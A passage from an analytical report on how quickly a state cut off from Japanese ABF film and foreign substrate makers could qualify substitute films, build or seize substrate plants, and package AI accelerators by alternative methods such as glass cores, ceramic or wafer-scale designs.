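If a promising recipe already exists and everything works, the technical part could take 21 weeks, or about five months: two weeks for laboratory tests, four for line trials, six for test substrates, two for assembly and seven for reliability tests. If the film fails the reliability tests, its maker has to build new test substrates and repeat the later stages, which adds 15 weeks. One failure would bring the total to 36 weeks, and two would bring it to 51. These durations are illustrative, apart from the JEDEC tests.

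### Documented times

Real films and laminates have usually taken much longer:

| Material | Start | Latest known stage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto's original film | Development in 1996 | Adopted by Intel in 1999 | About 3 years |
| Huazheng's CBF for computing chips | In trials by the end of 2022 | No volume orders reported by July 2026 | More than 3½ years |
| Huazheng's M7 laminate | First customer approvals in 2022 | Volume sales in the first half of 2025 | About 3 years |
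| Huazheng's low-expansion M7 laminate | Customer trials in 2023 | Small orders in 2025 | About 2 years |

At least one other packaging material has a shorter planned schedule. According to CTIweb's *Sumitomo Bakelite Announces Trial Launch of Liquid Encapsulant for Advanced Packages*, the Japanese company began trial sales in April 2026 of a liquid that seals advanced packages, and it hopes the liquid will be certified and adopted in 2027. DIGITIMES's *TSMC supply chain material maker AMC rides AI packaging yield boom* reports that a Taiwanese company's anti-warpage film had entered customer trials and that the company expected to begin mass production in the second half of 2026. These schedules are suppliers' targets, and neither material has to survive nine rounds of drilling and plating.

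Commercial caution partly explains the gap between five months and three years. Film accounts for so little of an accelerator's cost that a customer who switched would save very little and risk ruining far more valuable dies. Huazheng describes the same pattern in high-end laminates, where certification is strict and slow and customers rarely change suppliers afterwards.

Huazheng has also had limited money. It spent 201 million yuan (about $28 million) on research across all its products in 2024, and made a loss that year. A government could easily pay for ten film projects of that size, and it could order substrate makers to give those projects time on their production lines. Commercial film makers often have to wait for this access, especially when the lines are full of profitable orders.

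But caution probably doesn't explain the whole delay. American export controls gave Chinese chip designers a reason to prefer domestic suppliers well before 2026, and Huazheng's laminates reached volume sales in the same period. CBF did not, even though its trials began at about the same time as M7's approvals. Most likely, the film still had technical faults, at least on large boards. Chinese customers may also have seen no need to hurry while Ajinomoto kept supplying them. Trial results would show whether the film had faults, but the companies have not published them.

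The reported 30 percent cut in Ajinomoto's deliveries to China in 2026 should speed up the trials. Substrate makers that expect to lose their film have a reason to accept domestic film even if its yield is slightly lower. If China withdraws from a treaty several years from now, its film makers may be well past the stage Huazheng had reached in 2026.

### What could a state in a hurry skip?

A state that badly wanted accelerators could move faster than the commercial schedule by dropping price negotiations and repeated customer audits, and by accepting packages designed to last one or two years. It could also test several recipes at once and begin making boards before the tests were complete. If a recipe failed, the state would lose the boards made with it, but these cost much less than the dies.

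Shortening the reliability tests would cut the total time by less than a third. The longest tests take six weeks, and the state could do other work while they ran. If it replaced the full set with two weeks of temperature cycling and accelerated humidity tests, each round would take 10 weeks instead of 15. Three rounds, including the early laboratory and line work, would take 36 weeks instead of 51. Most of that time would go into adjusting the line, building boards and mounting silicon on them, none of which can be skipped.

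The state could still learn a good deal from shorter tests. A common approximation for solder is that damage from temperature cycling grows roughly with the square of the temperature swing, so JEDEC's 180-degree swing is about 13 times as damaging as a 50-degree swing in a server. If an accelerator goes through ten 50-degree swings a day, 280 test cycles do as much damage as a year of use and take six days.

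Heat ageing is harder to speed up. Engineers often estimate it with the Arrhenius equation, in which

AF = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

AF is how many times faster the material ages in the test, E is the activation energy of ageing, k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a typical assumption, a package ages 13 times faster at 150°C than at 100°C. Simulating one year of use therefore takes 28 days, only two weeks less than the standard test. A much hotter test would not help, because the resin softens at about 170°C and starts to fail in ways it would not in a server.

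The state can test a small number of packages if it tolerates failures. If each package has a probability p of failing within a year, the chance that n packages all survive an equivalent test is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 14 packages are tested and all survive, the state can be 95 percent confident that the yearly failure rate is below 20 percent. For the same confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, it needs 59 packages to survive without a failure, and for 1 percent it needs 299. These numbers hold only if the tested packages are typical of later production, which is why commercial customers insist on several batches.

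An emergency programme would therefore take about four months if an existing Chinese film worked on large boards at the first attempt, and eight months if it took three rounds. A film that needed a new resin or a better coating process could take one to two years. Matching GL in every respect might take longer, but the state would not have to, because its designers could shorten fast links or choose a smaller board to suit a weaker film.

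Yield could be a bigger obstacle than reliability, because skipping tests would not remove contamination from a film. A state could accept a film that ruined two-thirds of its boards, but it would then need more than twice the factory capacity it would need at a 70 percent yield. If its substrate factories were already full, using such a film would slow the buildup.

### What would unreliable packages cost?

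If 5 percent of the packages in a cluster of 10,000 accelerators failed each year, the cluster would lose 500 a year, or one every 17.5 hours. At 20 percent, it would lose 2,000 a year, or one every 4.4 hours.

Large training runs already cope with interruptions like these. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, about one every three hours. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the time training. At Meta's rate per accelerator, a cluster of 10,000 would stop every 5.1 hours. Additional package failures of 5 percent a year would shorten that interval to 3.9 hours, and failures of 20 percent would shorten it to 2.3 hours.

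Training survives a failure because the cluster regularly saves its progress, in what engineers call a checkpoint. When an accelerator fails, operators replace it with a spare and restart from the last checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If each save takes δ minutes and failures are M minutes apart on average, the best interval is roughly √(2δM). The following figures assume that a save stops training for one minute and that a restart takes ten, and they count package failures alone:

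| Accelerators | Packages failing per year | Time between failures | Time between saves | Training time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 17.5 hours | 46 minutes | 5% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 4.4 hours | 23 minutes | 12% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 1.75 hours | 14 minutes | 21% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 26 minutes | 7 minutes | 49% |

Training can tolerate bad packages as long as the time between failures is much longer than the time it takes to recover from one. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators meets that condition even at a 20 percent failure rate, but at that rate a cluster of 100,000 meets it only if its operators can replace a failed accelerator in much less than ten minutes. The larger cluster would need a failure rate of 2 percent to stop no more often than the smaller one.

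A 20 percent failure rate would also destroy about 2,000 sets of logic dies and memory in a year. If memory were the state's scarcest input, this loss could matter more than the lost training time.

Even so, a state might choose the worse film. Without spares, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators with a 20 percent failure rate would have on average about 10 percent fewer working over its first year. Together with the 12 percent of training time lost, it would do about 21 percent less work. Waiting three months for a perfectly reliable film would lose 25 percent of the year. The two options are close at this failure rate, but at 5 percent, starting at once would be much better.

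This comparison assumes that failures arrive at a steady rate, but failures from cracks often don't. Cracks grow a little with each heating and cooling, so packages from the same batch may run well for eight months and then fail within weeks of one another. A damaged microvia can lose its connection only when hot and regain it when it cools, which makes the faulty accelerator hard to find. Weak joints that fail early are less of a problem, because running the accelerators under heavy load for a few days before installation would expose many of them.

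The state could protect itself by keeping some packages in temperature-cycling ovens after the cluster started running. A week of cycling causes about as much damage as a year of use, so the test packages would soon be much more worn than those in the cluster. If they began to crack at the equivalent of eight months of use, operators would have most of those eight months to prepare replacements or reduce the temperature swings.

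## How fast could new substrate makers replace Ibiden and Unimicron?

A new film is useful only to a state with factories that can use it to make substrates. A company usually needs three to four years to go from deciding to build a substrate plant to running it, or perhaps two and a half in China. Losing access to finished substrates would seriously hurt a state with no plants of its own, but several plants in China already make large substrates with many layers. The three biggest makers there belong to foreign or Taiwanese companies, which could not take their factories with them if they left.

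### How long does a new plant take?

Ibiden's Ono plant has the best-documented schedule. According to Evertiq's *Ibiden expands IC substrate production with Ono plant*, Ibiden acquired the site in September 2021, started construction in December 2022 and finished the building in January 2025. Mass production was due to start in stages from October 2025. That schedule allows 49 months from acquisition to the start of production: 15 before construction, 25 for building, and nine to install and test the machines.

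Other plants have taken between two and five years:

| Plant | Decision or site | Construction | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden, Ono (Japan) | September 2021 | December 2022 to January 2025 | October 2025 |
| AT&S, Kulim (Malaysia) | Mid-2021 | Late 2021 to January 2024 | About early 2025 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics (Vietnam) | December 2021 | At an existing Samsung site | 2024 |
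| Qunce, third Suzhou plant (China) | – | 2022 | 2024 |
| Leading Interconnect, first Shenzhen plant (China) | Company founded in 2019 | – | First sales in 2023, mass production in 2024 |

The dates for Qunce, Unimicron's subsidiary in mainland China, come from Qunce Technology's *History, Development and Corporate Structure*. Leading Interconnect is a subsidiary of Zhen Ding, a Taiwanese circuit board maker. Zhen Ding's board approved a plan to list the subsidiary in Hong Kong, according to I-Connect007's *Zhen Ding Board Approves Subsidiary Leading Technology’s Hong Kong Listing Plan* (2026).

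A government that wanted to move quickly could cut most of the 15 months that Ibiden took before construction, since it could assign land and skip permits. In Taiwan this stage can take longer. Wang (2026) reports in *Taoyuan to sign high-end IC substrate MOU with Unimicron, Kinsus* that Taoyuan is planning a 40-hectare substrate zone where land preparation would begin in 2028. If construction started that year and went as fast as at Ono, the first boards would come out around 2031.

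Leading says it can build a moderate-sized plant and bring it into mass production in two to two and a half years, compared with about five years outside mainland China. The company was trying to attract investors, so this may be its best case, but Qunce's two years in Suzhou make it believable. Leading's second Shenzhen plant will be a rough test of the claim. Workers were installing machines there in 2026, and production should start in early 2027.

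A plant that has started production may still be years from full output. Leading sold about 12,700 panels of ABF substrates in 2023, 68,300 in 2024 and 123,300 in 2025. The whole company, which also makes substrates for phones and memory, lost 1.49 billion yuan (about $210 million) over those three years before making a profit in early 2026. A commercial newcomer has to persuade investors to accept such losses, but they would be unlikely to deter a government racing to build accelerators.

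Leading's yields probably improved a good deal within two years of its first sales, judging by its output figures. The company measures output at the build-up stage, where it apparently counts a panel each time it goes through. It recorded 9.1 passes for every panel sold in 2023 and 5.9 in 2025. Scrapping fewer panels would lower this ratio. Making simpler boards would too, but Leading's sales for AI and high-performance computing rose from 27 million to 716 million yuan over the same period, and those boards tend to have more layers.

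### Does qualification take 30 to 36 months?

People in the industry often say that a new substrate maker needs 30 to 36 months to qualify. Estimates prepared for investors are around two years for substrates in general and two to four years for those that carry high-performance processors. These figures cover everything from the first samples to stable mass production, including the time a company spends learning to make the substrates and the time its customers spend testing them.

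Individual companies' records show that the first approval can come sooner. Qunce says major customers generally take more than a year to validate its production facilities. Leading began buying ABF in 2022 and had completed its customers' validation by the end of 2023. Until then, it sold some of its boards through its parent company, which customers had already approved.

Moving from ordinary processor boards to the largest accelerator boards takes longer. Qunce Technology began mass production of ABF substrates in 2020 and of boards for packages with an interposer in 2023. It won a customer's certification for boards of 100 mm or more in 2025, five years after it started, even though it could draw on Unimicron's experience throughout. A lack of demand probably explains some of that time, since few Chinese customers needed boards that large in 2020. Leading appears to have made the same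 progression in about four years.

Thirty to 36 months is a fair estimate for a commercial newcomer making processor substrates, but too short for one starting from scratch with accelerator substrates. A company can develop samples on a pilot line while builders finish the plant, so adding this period to the construction time would overstate the total.

The figure is also a poor guide to how quickly a plant that already makes large boards could switch to a new design. Leading typically starts development six to 12 months before a customer's product is due. In an emergency, the limit would be one 15-week round of test boards and reliability tests. Lines that expose the wiring pattern with a laser need no new masks, so the plant could start volume production before that round ended.

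### Who makes ABF substrates in mainland China?

Plants in mainland China sold 7.7 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) of ABF substrates in 2025. Three companies accounted for 58.7 percent of that:

| Maker | Owner | Share in 2025 | Most demanding boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qunce | Unimicron (Taiwan) | 25.3% | 100 mm or more, certified by a customer in 2025 |
| AT&S's Chinese business | AT&S (Austria) | 20.9% | Not published |
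| Leading Interconnect | Zhen Ding (Taiwan) | 12.5% | 26 layers; up to 120 mm |
| Shennan Circuits | Chinese | Below 12.5% | About 20 layers in volume |
| Fastprint | Chinese | Below 12.5% | Small batches at the end of 2024 |

Qunce and Leading each paid the consultancy that supplied these shares for a market study, but the shares match the two companies' reported sales. Chinese-owned makers have at most 41 percent, and probably less, because Nan Ya PCB of Taiwan also has a substrate plant in Kunshan, near Shanghai.

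Leading has published the most about what its boards can do. It says it can mass-produce 100 by 100 mm boards with 24 or more layers, and that it has validated a 138 by 138 mm design with 28 layers in its laboratory. The trade counts copper layers, including those on the core, so a 9-2-9 board has 20. Leading also says it was the first company in mainland China to mass-produce substrates for packages with 11 or more chips, about as many as a large accelerator contains, counting its memory stacks.

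Leading's wiring is coarser than the best in Japan. Its finest lines in volume production are 9 µm wide with 12 µm spaces, close to the coarsest wiring in Katagiri's talk, where the finest was 2 µm. Three of Leading's lines would fit in the 75 µm gap between two pads discussed earlier, compared with twelve at 3 µm. A designer would therefore need more layers or a larger board.

Leading also claims to keep warpage within 0.1 percent, or about 0.1 mm across a 100 mm board. That figure is for a bare board, before an assembler solders silicon to it. Leading's AI sales are better evidence than its specifications because customers have paid for those boards, although the AI category also includes boards for ordinary server processors.

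The Chinese-owned companies are further behind. Shennan Circuits, based in Shenzhen, is mainland China's largest maker of package substrates overall, but it isn't among the top three for ABF substrates. In 2025 it reported that it could make boards of up to 20 layers in volume and was developing boards of 22 to 26. Twenty layers is enough for a 9-2-9 board, though size and yield can't be judged from layer count alone.

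Fastprint had passed several customers' certifications and reached small-batch production by December 2024, according to a company statement relayed by the investment platform Moomoo. Its line was mostly idle, and Fastprint said progress depended on demand and how quickly customers placed orders. An idle line is a commercial failure, but its spare capacity would be useful to a government planning a buildup.

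Zhuhai Access is another possible supplier. It started with coreless substrates, in which plated copper posts, rather than laser-drilled holes, connect the layers. A large substrate is harder to keep flat without a core, so the company's experience may not carry over to accelerators.

Huawei has not said who makes the substrates for its Ascend accelerators, but it sells enough of them that someone must be making suitable substrates in quantity. Leading has sold to several companies on the US Entity List, which bars them from receiving American goods without a licence. Huawei is on that list, but Leading doesn't name the customers. Taiwan restricts exports to Huawei, so plants in mainland China are the more likely source.

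### How many accelerator boards could existing plants make?

Leading's first Shenzhen plant recorded 280,000 panel passes in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 1.12 million. A 9-2-9 board needs nine passes if each pass adds a layer to both faces, so the plant could produce roughly 124,000 panels a year if it made only these boards. If the panels are the size of the one in the Meritz figures, each holds 20 boards of 10,000 mm².

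| Capacity in use | Passes a year | Panels a year | Good boards at 70% yield | Good boards at 30% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Shenzhen plant, early 2026 output | 1.12 million | 124,000 | 1.7 million | 0.75 million |
| First plant, filled with machines | 3.36 million | 373,000 | 5.2 million | 2.2 million |
| Both Shenzhen plants, filled | 6.72 million | 747,000 | 10.5 million | 4.5 million |

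The true numbers could be much lower. If Leading counts each face separately, every estimate halves. Large boards may also spend longer in each machine, and another stage, such as drilling thick cores or electrical testing, could become the bottleneck. But even half the lowest estimate is about 370,000 accelerators a year from one plant, and both Qunce and AT&S's Chinese business sell more ABF substrates than Leading does.

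Converting these lines would deprive Leading's other customers of boards for PCs, cars and network switches. The conversion would need few new machines, because the same presses, drills and plating baths already make large boards for some customers. Engineers would have to adjust the machines for the new design and then raise the yield, and this work would cause most of the delay. Four to six months seems a reasonable estimate for the first useful quantities.

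Filling an existing building with machines takes longer. In early 2026, Leading's first plant had 36 percent of the equipment it was designed to hold, and the company planned to install the rest by the end of the year. If it kept to that plan, it almost tripled its capacity in about nine months, while suppliers were willing to sell. Qunce is expanding more slowly and plans to buy three copper plating lines and 109 other machines, including laser drills, exposure tools and laminators, between 2027 and 2029.

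An embargo on machines would stop expansions like these only if the state had not prepared for it. Machines don't expire as build-up film does, so a government planning to leave a treaty could spend the preceding years buying presses and drills for half-empty plants, as an ordinary company might during a boom.

With plants like these, a state cut off from Japanese film would probably run out of film before it ran out of factory capacity. Making 124,000 panels with 18 layers of film each takes about 590,000 m² of film, regardless of yield.

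Leading's accounts also help estimate China's stocks of film. It spent 109 million yuan (about $15 million) on ABF in 2025 and recorded 727,000 passes. If each pass covers two faces of a Meritz-sized panel, Leading used about 385,000 m² at roughly $40 per square metre. That is close to the $50 implied by a world output of 10 million m², the highest of the estimates used earlier. If Leading counts each face separately, the price doubles to about $80, implying a world output nearer 6 million m². Either way, the lowest estimate of 2.5 million m² looks too small, so Chinese factories probably hold more film than that estimate suggests.

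Qunce is also trying to reduce its dependence on Ajinomoto. It has completed initial validation of Chinese materials to replace ABF and is working on production settings and yield. This adds usefully to the evidence on Huazheng and other film makers because Qunce is the largest ABF substrate maker in mainland China and its parent is one of Ajinomoto's major customers. But initial validation is an early stage, and Qunce has not said which film it is testing or on what size of board.

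### Could foreign-owned plants run without their owners?

The government could seize the plants of Unimicron, Zhen Ding, AT&S and Nan Ya PCB in a day, but keeping them running would depend on people, supplies and spare parts.

Most of the necessary people probably live nearby. Leading has 626 research staff and more than 300 engineers with over ten years' experience in substrates, and Qunce has more than 500 people in research. Some senior managers and engineers would presumably go home to Taiwan or Austria, which would probably disrupt the development of new kinds of board more than the production of existing ones.

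Automation makes a plant less dependent on individual experts. At Leading, a central system sends each product's settings to the machines and records the results. The company says it can copy production from one plant to another without adjusting the machines by hand. It stores the settings and results in mainland China. An owner that expected a seizure could try to delete the settings or lock the software before the government acted, but local engineers could reconstruct many of the settings from the boards and machines left behind.

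Materials are a bigger weakness. Four of Leading's five largest suppliers in 2025 were Japanese companies:

| Purchase | Supplier's country | Amount (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold salt for plating contacts | China | 283 |
| Core material, from a trading company | Japan | 125 |
| ABF | Japan | 109 |
| Core material, from a chemical group | Japan | 103 |
| Solder mask ink | Japan | 93 |

A Japanese cut-off of all these materials would do more damage than a cut-off of film alone. Glass cloth and core material matter most because Nittobo dominates the supply of low-expansion glass. Solder mask ink should be easier to replace because it is applied only once, after the fine wiring is finished, and its faults aren't buried under other layers. Leading also uses some of these materials in its phone substrates, so the table overstates what its ABF lines need.

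Spare parts would become a problem more gradually. Laser sources lose power, pumps wear out, and exposure tools need replacement optics. As an illustration, a plant that lost a tenth of its remaining machines each year to faults that local technicians couldn't repair would still have 81 percent of them after two years. It could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running. The losses would be uneven, and a line with no working laser drills stops even if all its presses work, but the government could move drills between plants.

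The plants also depend on their parent companies. In 2025, Qunce bought a fifth of its substrate-related materials from the rest of the Unimicron group, including finished substrates for resale. That share should fall, because Unimicron is separating its Chinese business. After the planned Hong Kong listing, Qunce will serve customers in mainland China, and the rest of the group will, with some exceptions, stop selling substrates to them. A Taiwanese ban on exporting Unimicron's substrates to China would then stop very little trade, because those customers would already be getting them from Suzhou.

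Taiwan could instead order Unimicron and Zhen Ding to stop supporting their Chinese plants, but this would probably give the Chinese government a reason to seize the plants. Taiwanese officials are already checking where companies actually make their goods. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in August that prosecutors had searched Unimicron, which said the investigation into product origin concerned printed circuit boards, not substrates.

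A seizure would also hurt customers elsewhere. The three largest makers in mainland China sold about 4.5 billion yuan of ABF substrates in 2025, roughly 8 percent of the world market. Some of those substrates stay in China, but in early 2026 Leading earned 43 percent of its revenue from customers outside the mainland, mostly in Taiwan. In a year of shortage, losing even part of this supply would raise prices for companies in the countries imposing the cut-off.

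### The United States

American companies design most of the leading accelerators, but the United States would be worse off than China if other countries refused to sell it substrates. It has pilot lines and makers of specialised boards, but nothing equivalent to China's substrate plants in Suzhou, Chongqing and Shenzhen.

Government support has been small by the industry's standards. In November 2023 the Defense Department awarded $39.9 million to Calumet Electronics, a circuit board maker in Michigan, and $46.2 million to GreenSource Fabrication in New Hampshire, to develop domestic production of advanced boards and substrates. By March 2026, the factories, machines and other long-term assets of Leading, which ranks only third in mainland China, had cost about 8.8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), roughly 14 times the two awards combined. Awards of this size can pay for a working process and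 trained engineers, which matter in an emergency, but not for making millions of accelerator boards.

An American company that chose a site today and kept to Ibiden's schedule would start production in about four years. It would then have to learn to make large boards at an acceptable yield. A Japanese or Taiwanese partner could speed up that learning by sending engineers and proven settings, as Unimicron did for Qunce. This help would be available to the United States as a treaty member, but much harder to get if it had withdrawn, because Japan and Taiwan would be among the countries deciding whether to cut it off.

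## Could AI accelerators be packaged without ABF substrates?

A state that lacked film or substrate factories could try to redesign the package to avoid ABF substrates. The substrate's replacement has to supply the dies with about a thousand amps, carry signals to other accelerators and keep a large assembly of silicon flat.

The signals that the substrate must carry are easier to handle than its fine wiring suggests, because the heaviest traffic, between processor and memory, stays on the interposer. *Wafer-scale Computing* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives 900 gigabytes per second as the speed of the links between Nvidia's H100 accelerators. At 100 gigabits per second on each pair of wires, these links need 72 pairs, or 144 contacts. An interposer 50 mm square with bumps 150 µm apart has about 110,000 contacts, and most of the rest carry power or ground. Some older packages with coarser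 wiring are therefore worth reconsidering.

| Option | Needs build-up film? | Needs a package substrate? | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass core | Yes, in most designs | Yes | None by August 2026 |
| Ceramic | No | Yes, a ceramic one | Mainframes, radar and radio modules |
| Resin with glass cloth | No | Yes, with coarser wiring | Phone and memory chips |
| Fan-out | Yes, for accelerators | Yes, for accelerators | Phone processors, without a substrate |
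| Mounting directly on the circuit board | No | No | Test boards only |
| Wafer-scale | No | No | Cerebras and Tesla |
| Smaller packages | Yes, often less | Yes, a smaller one | Earlier accelerators |

### Glass cores

A glass core is a solid sheet, 0.6 to 1 mm thick, that replaces the cloth and resin at the centre of a substrate (van Eisden, Khurana and colleagues, *Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration*, 2026). To make holes in it, a laser alters the glass at each spot, and a chemical then etches those spots faster than the rest. After filling the holes with copper, the manufacturer adds wiring layers by the usual semi-additive process, insulating them with ABF, a light-sensitive resin or both. The process chart in SEMI and GNC's *Glass Core Substrate Market and Development Trends* (2026) also includes a step for laminating build-up film.

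A package with a glass core therefore still needs build-up film and a substrate. It doesn't need the low-expansion glass cloth used in organic cores, which would help a state that had lost access to Nittobo's cloth. Glass cores also warp about half as much as organic ones because glass makers can choose a thermal expansion of roughly 3 to 10 ppm per degree, according to Tom's Hardware's *Glass substrate roadmaps examined*.

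The effect of glass cores on film consumption is uncertain. A glass-core package that Intel showed in January 2026 had ten wiring layers on each side, one more than a 9-2-9 board. But Samsung Electro-Mechanics says that glass lowers the number of layers (Financial News, 2026). Going from 18 layers to 14 would save about a fifth of the film.

Light-sensitive resins might eventually replace build-up film on glass. In 2024, Intel was considering several insulators besides ABF (3D InCites, *IFTLE 587 Intel Glass Core Substrate Update*, 2024). But the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects TSMC's next packaging technology, CoPoS, to use glass between layers of ABF (Zafar, *NVIDIA's Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier*, 2026).

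Engineers studied glass cores years ago and dropped them because they cost too much, according to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026). Intel revived interest in 2023, and several manufacturers now have samples or pilot lines:

| Maker | Latest reported stage | Target for production |
|---|---|---|
| Absolics (South Korean-owned, plant in the US) | Reliability tests on packages in Taiwan, July 2026 | End of 2026, originally early 2024 |
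| Samsung Electro-Mechanics (South Korea) | Pilot line; joint venture for cores, July 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| LG Innotek (South Korea) | Prototypes since 2024 | Around 2028 |
| Dai Nippon Printing (Japan) | Pilot line since December 2025 | Fiscal 2028 |
| Intel (US) | Demonstration packages | Around 2030 |
| BOE (China) | 24-layer samples with customers, October 2026 | None reported |

LG Innotek's 2028 date comes from *LG Innotek targets 2028 glass substrate supply as it expands beyond smartphones* (Chiang, 2026). Samsung Electro-Mechanics (2025) earlier said only that mass production would start after 2027, so its present target is slightly more ambitious. Sources disagree about TSMC's plans. Kuo expects CoPoS to enter mass production with glass in the second half of 2028, while TrendForce expects TSMC to commercialize glass cores after 2030. An equipment supplier says the use of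 glass in CoPoS is still under review.

There are reasons to doubt the optimistic dates. During early testing, Absolics broke hundreds of panels every couple of days. Toolmakers have worked seriously on glass panels only since about 2023, and van Eisden and colleagues write that the reliability of glass-core substrates mounted on circuit boards is still not fully understood. SEMI and GNC expect limited production from about 2028 and find that companies closest to final assembly are the most cautious.

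Early output would also be modest. The first phase of Absolics' plant can make 12,000 m² of substrate a year. If 75 percent of that area became boards of 10,000 mm² and 70 percent of them worked, the plant would supply enough for 630,000 accelerators a year.

BOE, a Chinese display maker, matters most if China is the withdrawing state. BOE says its glass substrate samples measure more than 100 by 100 mm and have passed several reliability tests (DIGITIMES, *BOE's 24-layer glass substrates reach AI chip packaging trials*, 2026). Their size and 24 layers are about the same as those of a large accelerator board. But samples are little evidence of yield, and if BOE's wiring layers contain ABF, an ABF cut-off would stop its production too.

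### Ceramic and older resin substrates

Mainframe computers used large ceramic substrates long before ABF existed. IBM's 3081, introduced in 1980, had modules 90 mm across with 33 ceramic layers and more than a hundred chips each. Ceramic substrates contain no build-up film and barely warp.

Makers of modern ceramic substrates start with soft tape made from ceramic powder and binders. They punch or laser-drill holes in each sheet, fill them with metal paste and print wiring on top. Then they stack the sheets, press them together and fire them at 850 to 900°C. Inspectors can reject a bad sheet before stacking, so each added layer need not lower yield the way it does in an ABF substrate.

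The printed lines are 30 to 50 µm wide. None would fit through the 75 µm gap between two pads, so each layer could bring out only one row of contacts. Leading's 9 µm lines would bring out four rows. Since an accelerator has few fast signals, extra ceramic layers could probably compensate. A manufacturer could also add fine copper and polyimide wiring on top of the ceramic.

Size and output are harder problems. Ceramic shrinks when fired, and van Eisden and colleagues report difficulty with packages larger than 80 to 100 mm. Most panels are only 150 or 200 mm square. A 200 mm panel holds four 90 mm modules, so at a 70 percent yield a million accelerators would need 357,000 panels, five times as many as with organic substrates. The stiff ceramic also strains the small bumps above it. It expands less than the circuit board below, a mismatch that mainframe makers handled by using pins or springy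 contacts instead of solder.

Bismaleimide triazine (BT) resin, an older material, is still common in substrates for phone and memory chips. The insulating layers of a BT substrate contain glass cloth, as its core does, so it needs no build-up film. The cloth makes small holes harder to drill. With lines and spaces of 25 µm, each layer routes out two rows of contacts, half as many as at Leading's line width.

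Chinese companies already make BT substrates for phones, and Chinese laminate makers sell low-loss resins with glass cloth. A state could combine the two into a coarse accelerator substrate without Japanese film. The main uncertainty is whether the substrate could be made large enough, because phone and memory substrates are usually less than 20 mm across and have few layers. Ordinary glass cloth would also expand more than Nittobo's when heated, which would worsen warpage.

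Either kind of coarse substrate would still need an interposer on top, because wide bump spacing limits how fast neighbouring dies can exchange data. *FoldedHexaTorus* (2025) describes this limit for organic substrates.

### Fan-out and mounting on the circuit board

Fan-out packaging surrounds bare dies with moulded resin and builds thin wiring layers across both. The insulator in these layers is usually polyimide, applied as a liquid, and the wires can be as narrow as 2 µm. Since 2016 TSMC has used the method to package phone processors that sit directly on the main board, with no substrate.

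In accelerators, fan-out wiring usually replaces the silicon interposer. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 2* describes one such package, which still sits on a standard organic substrate. Fan-out copper is only a few micrometres thick, so it is poorly suited to carrying a thousand amps across a large package.

A state that tried to extend fan-out further would replace ABF with another Japanese material, light-sensitive polyimide, for which companies such as Toray and Asahi Kasei lead the market. Equipment is less of an obstacle for China. The Chinese toolmaker CFMEE has qualified a machine that prints 2 µm wiring on panels of 510 by 515 mm, according to TrendForce's *China Breaks Into Panel-level Packaging* (2026), and two leading Chinese packaging companies have a smaller version for wafers.

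Nvidia has been testing a more direct way to eliminate the substrate, called CoWoP, which bonds the interposer, with its dies and memory, straight onto a reinforced circuit board. This shortens the wiring and reduces signal loss, according to I-Connect007. Wang reports in *Nvidia's CoWoP PCB architecture targets ABF substrates but faces warpage risk* that sample boards were being tested in 2025, and in *Nvidia narrows CoWoP PCB partners to three amid advanced packaging crunch* that Nvidia has since narrowed its board partners to three.

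CoWoP moves the fine wiring from the substrate onto a much larger board. If a 300 by 300 mm board had ten fine layers, each with about one fault per square metre, as in the better of the earlier illustrative factories, only 41 percent of boards would be free of faults. Confining the fine wiring to the area under the accelerators would help, but assembly adds its own losses. If four accelerators share a board and each bonds correctly 95 percent of the time, 19 percent of boards will have at least one badly bonded accelerator. With a substrate, the assembler can test each accelerator before soldering it to the board.

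TrendForce considers CoWoP very early and uncertain. Circuit board makers told a Taiwanese newspaper that customers have little reason to switch while substrates are mature and affordable. Customers would have a reason if the substrate supply were cut off, but the boards would still be as hard to produce.

### Wafer-scale processors

Cerebras, an American company, sells the best-proven accelerator without a package substrate. It keeps almost a whole wafer in one piece, 46,225 mm² of silicon, and runs wires across the strips where a factory normally cuts the dies apart. Every wafer has defects, so the design includes spare cores and links to replace faulty ones.

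Cerebras' package consists of a circuit board, a custom connector, the wafer and a water-cooled plate. Solder would fail at this size because a circuit board 215 mm wide expands about 0.19 mm more than silicon when heated by 60 degrees. The connector absorbs the movement, as Cerebras' *Building a Wafer-Scale Deep Learning Chip* explains. The company had to invent its own machines to align and assemble the parts. More than 300 voltage regulators feed current into the wafer from above, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

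Wafer-scale processors have attracted large commercial orders. Converge Digest's *Cerebras Files for IPO with Wafer Scale Alternative to GPUs* reports that OpenAI has agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems. The third generation of Cerebras' processor has 900,000 cores, according to the company's *Prospectus* (2026).

The design also avoids HBM by keeping memory on the wafer, which could matter more to a withdrawing state than avoiding film. TSMC made the first version with a 16 nm process, which is far from the most advanced, but that version held only 18 gigabytes. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so training a trillion-parameter model would take about 890 of these wafers for memory alone. The alternative is to keep most of the data in ordinary memory outside the wafer and stream it in, which requires a different system and different software.

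For Tesla's Dojo processor, TSMC placed 25 separate dies on a carrier wafer and connected them with fan-out wiring. According to a TSMC paper abstract quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Day Supercomputer Chip Teaser*, this method eliminates both the substrate and the circuit board. The resulting "training tile" went into production, according to Clarke's *Tesla's Dojo 'training tile' in production at TSMC*, but few companies followed. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC's System-on-Wafer Platform Goes 3D*, names only Cerebras and Tesla as designers of wafer-scale processors and calls such processors extremely complex to develop and produce. UCLA CHIPS's *Expect a Wave of Wafer-Scale Computers* reports that TSMC planned a more powerful version for 2027. TSMC would be very unlikely to offer it to a state under embargo.

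### Smaller packages and more of them

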